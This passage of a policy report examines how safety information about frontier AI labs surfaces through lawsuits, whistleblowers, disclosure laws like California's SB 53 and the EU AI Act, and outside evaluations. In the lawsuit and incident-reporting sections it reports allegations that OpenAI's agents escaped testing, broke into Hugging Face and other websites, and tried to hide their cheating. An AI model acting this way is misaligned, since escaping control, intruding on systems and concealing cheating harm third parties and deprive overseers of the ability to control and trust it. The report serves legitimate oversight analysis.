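None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Like S. 4825, they will lapse in January, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the September bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it is unclear how many moderate Democrats would support it in the next Congress. Democrats expect at least 54 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes that most bills need and the 67 that would override President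 Trump's veto, but committees can issue subpoenas without reaching either threshold.

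## Lawsuits and whistleblowers under public and private ownership

Casar could not subpoena OpenAI because his party was in the minority, but anyone with a plausible legal claim against a private lab can demand its internal documents through a lawsuit. An employee who already has the documents can disclose them without going to court. Neither route requires the owner's consent, but state ownership can make both much harder.

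### How lawsuits bring out documents

Before trial in a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. A party can withhold a document if it is privileged (a lawyer's advice, for example) or if finding it would cost too much for what is at stake. If a company deliberately destroys emails to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to assume that they were damaging.

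Companies usually obtain a protective order that lets only the parties, their lawyers and their experts see this material. But US courts presume that evidence in a trial or an important filing is open to the public, so a company that wants to keep it sealed has to persuade the judge.

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI led courts to unseal more than 100 documents before the trial, according to Briefly's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails*. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million when it was a nonprofit, accused its leaders of misleading him about its move to a for-profit structure. The unsealed documents included the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Swift's (2026) *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* reported that extracts appeared in court filings in January 2026, along with Brockman's sworn testimony about them. Until then nobody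 had known that the diary existed, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*.

Most of these documents concern money and control, because the suit did. The Next Web reported that Brockman asked himself in one entry, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The testimony of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, is more relevant to safety. He confirmed that, shortly before the board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he had written a 52-page memo for board members accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. That helps outsiders decide how far to trust the company's assurances, but it doesn't show whether a particular model can help make a pathogen. To get test results that do, someone would need a legal claim to which those results were relevant.

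In another case, a group of writers sued Meta for training its models on their books. Documents that became public in January 2025 showed that staff had used LibGen, a library of pirated books, after the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg. Meta had asked Judge Vince Chhabria to seal much of this material. He refused, concluding that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than protect its business from competitors. Meta won the main copyright ruling that June, but the documents remained public. By contrast, judges do not routinely check whether officials have classified a record to avoid embarrassment.

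### What the states want from OpenAI

State attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. On 12 June 2026 a coalition of them served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on subjects including its treatment of minors and its models' tendency to flatter users, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*. Several states have also filed suits of their own, one of them before that subpoena:

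| State | Filed in 2026 | Main allegations | What the suit seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | False safety claims and a defective product | Injunctions, up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and damages, including from Altman personally |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October | False safety claims and harm to children | Compliance with consumer-protection law and an end to dangerous practices, according to four of the states |
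| California | 16 November | Unsafe testing of AI agents | An injunction, removal of a public nuisance, surrender of gains, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant |

*OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) describes the four states' aims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

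Evidence disclosed in one lawsuit can be used in another. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes press reports of Brockman's diary to argue that OpenAI's leaders were planning as early as 2017 to make a profit.

California's suit contains the most useful safety information. It alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). According to the suit, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 28 of these incidents (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations, but if the figures are right, a state investigation revealed dozens of undisclosed incidents before discovery began. California also alleges that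 OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with a subpoena the state served in late September, so discovery could reveal more.

The injunction may matter more than the penalties because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people the company misled. A settlement might bring about the same changes to testing, but it could also leave much of the evidence sealed. In August, Meta ended a trial over social media addiction with an $18 billion settlement that requires stronger protections for children, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

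### Suing a government lab

Most of Florida's claims would fail if OpenAI were a US government laboratory. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the federal government unless Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows suits over injuries that government employees cause through carelessness, but the injured person must first file a claim with the agency and give it six months to respond. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

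Florida accuses OpenAI of fraudulent misrepresentation, but the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes such claims against the federal government. Florida also relies on strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took care, and the Act does not allow that either. Florida also could not collect penalties from a federal laboratory under its own consumer-protection law.

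That leaves negligence claims, against which the government has another defence. The Act does not cover "discretionary" decisions, meaning choices that involve policy judgement, even if officials make them badly. This exception defeated claims by families who lived downwind of the atomic tests in Nevada. In 1984 a federal judge found that officials had negligently failed to warn them about fallout, and awarded damages to some of the families. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987 because it regarded the decisions about warnings as policy choices. Congress created a compensation scheme three years later.

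A clear rule can remove this defence. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed because officials have no discretion to skip a mandatory step. A law requiring a state-owned lab to run particular tests before releasing a model would therefore make it easier to sue the lab for skipping them.

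People who want a court order instead of money can use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful agency decisions. However, a judge normally reviews the file the agency compiled, and the challenger seldom gets discovery, so a warning missing from that file could easily stay hidden.

A state-owned company could be much easier to sue than a government laboratory. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), a man was injured when his boat hit a power line that workers for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company, were raising from a river. The Supreme Court held that the federal government's immunity from suits over discretionary decisions did not protect the TVA, because Congress had said that it could "sue and be sued". In its commercial work, such as selling electricity, the TVA is liable much as a private firm would be. A state-owned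 AI company that sold access to its models would be similarly liable if Congress gave it the same clause. A half-owned lab under S. 4825 would remain a private corporation and probably have no immunity.

### *United States v. Reynolds*

Whoever owns the lab, the government can try to keep evidence out of court by claiming the state-secrets privilege. The U.S. Supreme Court first formally recognised this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about a plane crash.

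On 6 October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act and asked for the accident report and the surviving crew members' statements. The Air Force refused. Its secretary formally claimed that the papers were privileged, and its senior lawyer swore that the Air Force could not release them without seriously hampering national security.

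The trial judge told the government to show him the report privately so that he could decide whether it contained secrets. When the government refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000 in total. An appeals court agreed with him.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three without reading the report. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally, after considering the matter. The judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If the circumstances show such a danger, the judge should not insist on seeing the document, even in private. The more a claimant needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the government's claim, but even the greatest need cannot override a genuine military secret.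 The Court thought the widows could manage without the report because the Air Force had offered to let them question the surviving crew. The widows settled for $170,000, according to the ABA Journal, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s. In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found it through an internet search. It described an engine fire on a plane that lacked the heat shields Air Force orders required. The crew had also made mistakes in the emergency, and nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that the secret project had nothing to do with the cause of the crash. The report did not reveal how the secret equipment worked.

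The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case in 2003, arguing that the Air Force had lied, but the Court declined. They then sued for fraud and lost. In 2005 an appeals court reasoned that the Air Force might honestly have feared revealing how the B-29 itself worked, which could have been sensitive at the time. This is possible, but it does not explain why a judge could not have read the report and released the pages about the heat shields.

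Since 2009, Justice Department policy has forbidden officials to claim the state secrets privilege to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but officials largely enforce this rule themselves. The government can also claim the privilege in a suit between private parties. In 2010 it persuaded an appeals court, by six votes to five, to dismiss a case against Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary accused of planning flights that took CIA prisoners to be tortured.

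Suppose a hacker used the dangerous prompt in the earlier example to contaminate a town's water. If the lab were private, the residents' lawyers could probably obtain the colleague's written warning through discovery. If the government owned the lab and had classified the report containing the warning, it could claim the state secrets privilege over the whole document. A judge today might well read the report privately and order officials to release the warning without the prompt, but *Reynolds* does not guarantee this.

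### What employees of private labs risk

The colleague who wrote the warning could also disclose it herself. A private lab might fire her, sue her for revealing trade secrets, or try to take back her shares, which could be worth far more than her salary.

OpenAI used this last threat until May 2024. It asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign, expecting to give up shares that made up most of his family's wealth. The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. Within a week OpenAI said it would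 not take anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

A leak to a journalist therefore ended the policy before any court or regulator ruled on it. Kokotajlo kept his shares, and in June he and 12 other current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

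California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, or who report a breach of the law's rules on safety disclosure. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

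These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the water-treatment report by chance might not qualify. They also do not cover disclosures to journalists.

A federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. His office says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the government or Congress. Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, back pay and compensation. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

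Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, also recommend that lab employees be able to report dangers to "appropriate government offices" without fear of retaliation. This is sensible while the labs are private. If the government owned the lab, an employee would be reporting to her employer unless the office was independent of the officials who ran the lab.

### What government employees risk

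Government employees who work on unclassified projects have better protection in one important respect. Most federal civil servants may report a substantial and specific danger to public safety to anyone, including a journalist, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, used this right in 2003 when he told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from some overnight flights. The government dismissed him because a regulation barred the disclosure. In 2015, almost nine years after his dismissal, the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because a regulation is not a statute.

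A separate law protects employees of federal contractors who report similar dangers to managers, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office or members of Congress, but it does not cover reports to the press. Workers who raise nuclear-safety concerns can also sue. Walter Tamosaitis, the Hanford engineer who lost his place on the waste-plant project, sued and received $4.1 million in a 2015 settlement.

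Classification removes the right to tell the press. Someone with a clearance who gives a journalist defence secrets can get up to ten years in prison for each charge under the Espionage Act of 1917, and cannot argue in her defence that the public needed to know. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, to more than five years for leaking one report on Russian attempts to hack US election systems.

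Intelligence staff must instead use official channels. Under a 1998 law, an employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee may approach the committees directly, but only after telling the agency's head and following instructions on how to protect classified information. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress, but not a difference of opinion about policy. A manager who had released a risky model would probably describe an objection to the release as a policy disagreement.

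The process can fail even when an inspector general supports the complaint. In August 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general reviewed a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival, and judged it credible. The acting director of national intelligence, advised by the Justice Department that the complaint was not an urgent concern, withheld it from Congress for several weeks. He handed it over only after the dispute had become public.

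| | Private lab under SB 53 | Government lab, unclassified work | Intelligence agency, classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff who handle serious safety risks | Most civil servants | Staff who use official channels |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, certain colleagues | Usually anyone, including journalists | Inspectors general, managers and, under set procedures, the intelligence committees |
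| Who decides a retaliation claim | A court | An administrative board, then a court | Mainly officials within the executive branch |
| Main risks of telling a journalist | Dismissal, a trade-secrets suit, possibly lost shares | Dismissal, though usually unlawful | Prison and loss of clearance |

### Leaks from private labs and secret programmes

These penalties suggest that private labs should leak more readily than secret government programmes, and they do seem to leak sooner. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024, and by July employees had told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its safety tests into about a week. In the programme Rockefeller had questioned, the NSA wiretapped some Americans' international communications without warrants for about four years before the New York Times exposed it, having held the story for about a year at the government's request.

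The largest government leaks have contained far better evidence than leaks from AI labs. Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers most of the 7,000-page Pentagon Papers in 1971. In 2013, Edward Snowden's documents let outsiders read a secret court order for millions of phone records. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the bulk collection was unlawful, and Congress ended it. Leaks from AI labs have mostly consisted of employees' accounts, as when staff at OpenAI and Anthropic warned reporters in November 2026 about unreleased models. Such accounts can lead journalists and legislators to ask questions, but outsiders cannot use them to check a test.

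Private companies can have large document leaks too. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave regulators, Congress and the press tens of thousands of pages, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers. She testified to the Senate within weeks of the first stories and was not prosecuted. Ellsberg, by contrast, faced charges that could have sent him to prison for more than a century, until a judge dismissed them because of government misconduct, and Snowden still lives in Russia.

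The famous cases also make secret programmes look leakier than they are, because nobody can count the secrets that never came out. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were building, and the memo about hiding its human experiments stayed secret for more than four decades. Managers of a state-owned lab could similarly limit leaks by dividing up the work, so that engineers who knew a model was about to be released would not know it had failed a test.

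## Laws that require private AI companies to disclose

Disclosure laws can bring out safety information earlier than leaks and lawsuits, which usually do so after something has gone wrong. The laws require companies to publish how they test their models and to report serious accidents to officials. California and the European Union have such laws in force for frontier models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators wrote them mainly with private companies in mind, and a government that took over a lab could escape many of the duties.

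### Three laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, protects some whistleblowers at AI labs, but it is mostly about what companies must publish. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, though most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards they apply, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders took part. They can publish these summaries in a system card.

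The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about following it, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for models. This encourages companies to keep their promises but also to promise little, because a framework that requires managers to "consider" a bad test result is much harder to break than one that requires them to delay the release.

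New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The Act now closely resembles SB 53, but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and lets the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules.

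The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Their developers must publish a summary of the training data and keep technical documents ready for the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

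| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force for new models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Developers with the most duties | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as in California | Those with models on the EU market above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
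| What the public gets | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments at release | Safety framework and transparency reports | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| What only officials get | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Technical documents, incident reports and, under the Code, full safety frameworks and model reports |
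| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European and Californian laws differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. Europe could fine a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover up to $600 million, whereas California would have to prove 600 separate violations to fine it that much.

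### What the public sees and what officials see

Under SB 53, the biosecurity researcher from the earlier example could learn the basic result without requesting it, because the lab would have to publish a summary of its biological risk assessment by the day it released the model. But she would have no right to the test questions, the scoring rules or a full account of how hard the testers tried. The lab could also make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would have to explain what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years, but no official would check the redactions before publication.

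SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that they use internally, normally every three months. Developers do not have to publish these summaries. The law exempts them from public-records requests, along with incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, because the legislature thought that releasing them might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

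The exemption is reasonable for details of a flaw that nobody has fixed, but it has no time limit and also covers harmless conclusions. It matters most for unreleased models, because a developer has to publish a report only when it makes a model available to someone else. The public therefore has no right to learn anything specific about the powerful internal models that worried staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in November.

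The Office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. From January 2027 it must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. Since only a handful of companies are large enough for SB 53's main duties to apply, the Office may have to leave out a lot of detail to stop readers from guessing which company had an accident.

The European Code divides information in a similar way. Companies give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, but they publish summaries only if these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for documents, but it can withhold them to protect commercial interests or public security.

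Even officials may not hear about some alarming events. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes stolen weights and loss of control over a model only when they cause death or injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so the break-in would probably qualify only under a separate category for models that deceive their developer. The agents tried to hide their cheating, but the deception must also undermine the developer's controls in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI could dispute that. The European Code calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

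### Enforcement so far

California's largest case against a frontier lab since SB 53 took effect seems to rest mainly on older law. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, the usual maximum under its consumer-protection laws, while SB 53 allows $1 million. Those older laws apply to any business and do not depend on whether an event counts as a critical safety incident.

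SB 53 could still help the state. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law. His office was already checking AI companies' compliance with California law more widely when it demanded documents from OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). If those documents showed that OpenAI had broken its published framework, he could seek penalties for that too.

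New York cannot enforce its law until January. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. So it is too early to judge whether any of the three laws makes labs disclose things they would rather hide.

### The threat of federal pre-emption

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress has not passed such a law for AI, but the Trump administration has tried to discourage state regulation without one. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied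 some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, the privacy group that criticised President Trump's national-security memorandum, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. EPIC has a strong case on the order itself, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it needs a constitutional or statutory argument.

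States may weaken a challenged law before a court rules on it. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and in May the governor signed a weaker replacement before any judge had ruled. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's law dealt with automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, so the episode is only indirect evidence about SB 53. California also has much more money for a long lawsuit, and more reason to fight one because most leading labs are based there.

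### Proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents with checks by independent organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes the draft's proposed three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

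Opponents focused on that clause. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project as saying that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Examiner reported that existing laws would survive, but Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* warned that states could no longer enforce laws on AI development.

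LawAI defended the draft with reservations. Officials had just improvised a "heavy-handed response" to one company on doubtful legal authority and without due process, and LawAI wanted Congress to establish a proper procedure instead. This is a good argument for a federal law, but it does not explain why the states should have to stop legislating.

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than SB 53. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and any loss of control over a frontier model would count as one, even if nobody was hurt. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10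 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the frameworks were good enough.

The assessor would report at least every six months and could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Each report would have to describe any limits on the assessor's access. The company would have to publish a redacted copy, and federal or state officials could challenge any redaction they thought too broad. SB 53 has no comparable provisions for an assessor.

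But the bill would exempt the assessors' reports and supporting documents from FOIA once the Commerce Department had them, so the department could withhold them without showing that disclosure would cause harm. The bill would also protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Perhaps few organisations would take the work without that protection, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

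The bill also covers orders like the one that restricted Fable 5. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and no official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. The secretary would have to send Congress each order within three days and publish the final ones, but would not have to publish provisional orders, which could last 45 days. The Fable 5 restrictions lasted 18 days, so under this bill Congress would have seen the government's reasons but the public might not have.

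The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover almost exactly these subjects. It is unclear whether "new" would spare existing laws. On 19 November Trahan called for a rewrite that would let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones, Broadband Breakfast reports. That would answer Haworth's objection, but someone would have to decide which rules are more protective if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but no audits.

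Supporters say that a single standard would spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says it would give developers "clear rules of the road" while protecting Americans from catastrophic risk. State rules on frontier safety differ fairly little, since New York copied much of California's law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

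Two of the companies have published their own plans. One is Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which appeared nearly three months before California enacted SB 53 and proposed much the same approach. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and system cards, and certify that they followed the framework. Lying about their compliance would be illegal. Anthropic argued that government testing standards would be out of date within months, and that a legal duty to publish would stop companies from withdrawing what they now disclose voluntarily. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

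This approach is weak because a company can truthfully publish an inadequate safety plan and follow it exactly. It also would not require an outsider to check the company's test results. The approach is better as a first step than as a complete system, and Anthropic also presented it as a first step.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes adding yearly audits of large developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the Commerce Department's testing unit was then called, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before release. The developer would publish the Center's findings and its own response. But the Center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

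OpenAI's deadline would prevent an understaffed agency from delaying a model indefinitely. But the poorly funded Center could easily miss it, and then the public would have no findings. The plan also relies on the developer to publish unfavorable findings about its own model. It would be safer to let the Center publish its findings too, especially since officials have reportedly told it to stop releasing reports.

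### If the government took over a covered lab

If the US government bought one of these labs and turned it into a federal laboratory in San Francisco, SB 53 might stop applying to it even if nobody raised a constitutional objection. The law covers a "person" who trains a frontier model, and US courts usually presume that this word does not include the government. In 2019, for instance, the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was not a "person" entitled to use a procedure for challenging patents. If the laboratory stopped selling access to its model and relied on public money, it might also fall below the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

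SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. No court has yet had to interpret this exclusion. A court could read it narrowly, as a way to keep California out of military operations that use AI, or it could decide that everything a federal laboratory lawfully does is federal activity, which would leave the laboratory with almost no risks to report.

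The constitutional doctrine of intergovernmental immunity prevents states from regulating the federal government directly unless Congress clearly allows it. The doctrine goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Court ruled that Kentucky could not require federal sites to obtain state air-pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly allowed it. The sites included army bases and power plants belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a corporation wholly owned by the federal government. California therefore probably could not fine a federal AI laboratory or a wholly federally owned AI company for refusing to publish a safety framework. Congress changed the pollution law the next year to make federal sites obtain the permits, and it could similarly make federal AI projects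 follow state disclosure laws.

If a private contractor ran the laboratory, California would have a better case. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let a state require companies that sold alcohol to military bases to label the bottles and report their shipments. The state could regulate the government's suppliers as long as it did not regulate the government itself or treat its suppliers worse than others. SB 53 treats all large developers alike, which helps California. But in 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a California law on cleaning up a contaminated site where a contractor was working for the Energy Department. The court concluded that the law singled out the site and in effect regulated the department's own work. An order to publish a federal model's test results might meet the same objection, and no court has decided whether reporting duties for AI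 are closer to the alcohol rules or the cleanup law.

The half-owned labs in S. 4825 would probably remain subject to state law. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1824 that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign character in that company's business. But that case concerned Georgia's shares in a bank, and the federal government could argue that holding half the votes in a strategically important lab is different.

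The federal government can weaken SB 53 without buying shares in a developer. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the Defense Department commissioned a model and the contract barred the lab from disclosing the test results, the lab could claim that the contract overrode its duty to publish them. A court would have to decide how direct the conflict must be for the exemption to apply.

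The FRONTIER Act would not fill the gap. It has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity, and it would let developers postpone publishing a report on a model they supply under a national-security confidentiality agreement. They would have to send the report to the Commerce Department, but the public might not see it until someone released the model without those restrictions, which might never happen. Penalties would also be awkward to enforce against a federal laboratory, because the US attorney general would be suing another part of the same government.

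The EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because its definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities. It excludes AI systems only where they are placed on the market or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes. A federal laboratory that supplied one version of its model to the US Air Force and sold another to European hospitals would probably have to comply for the second version. However, the exclusion refers to AI systems, while the disclosure duties apply to the underlying models, and no court has decided how the exclusion works when both versions share one model.

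The Commission would also have trouble making a foreign government pay a fine. States generally have no immunity from foreign courts in commercial disputes, but their property is much harder to seize than a company's. Restricting the model's sale in Europe would be a stronger threat. The Commission could therefore have a better legal claim to an American government laboratory's safety documents than California officials, at least while the laboratory wanted European customers.

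## Outside evaluations, securities filings and incident reports from private labs

The new disclosure laws have had little time to work, so most of what outsiders learned about frontier labs in 2026 came from other sources. Anthropic let evaluators study its internal data, then applied to sell shares to the public, which required it to disclose its risks to investors. OpenAI published accounts of agents that had misbehaved. In most cases, the public saw the conclusions but not the underlying evidence.

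### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic periodically publishes risk reports, in which it makes a case about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, each risk report covers several, including unreleased ones. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed parts of two of these reports.

In the first, from February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but largely because of evidence outside the report, such as its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too vague, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

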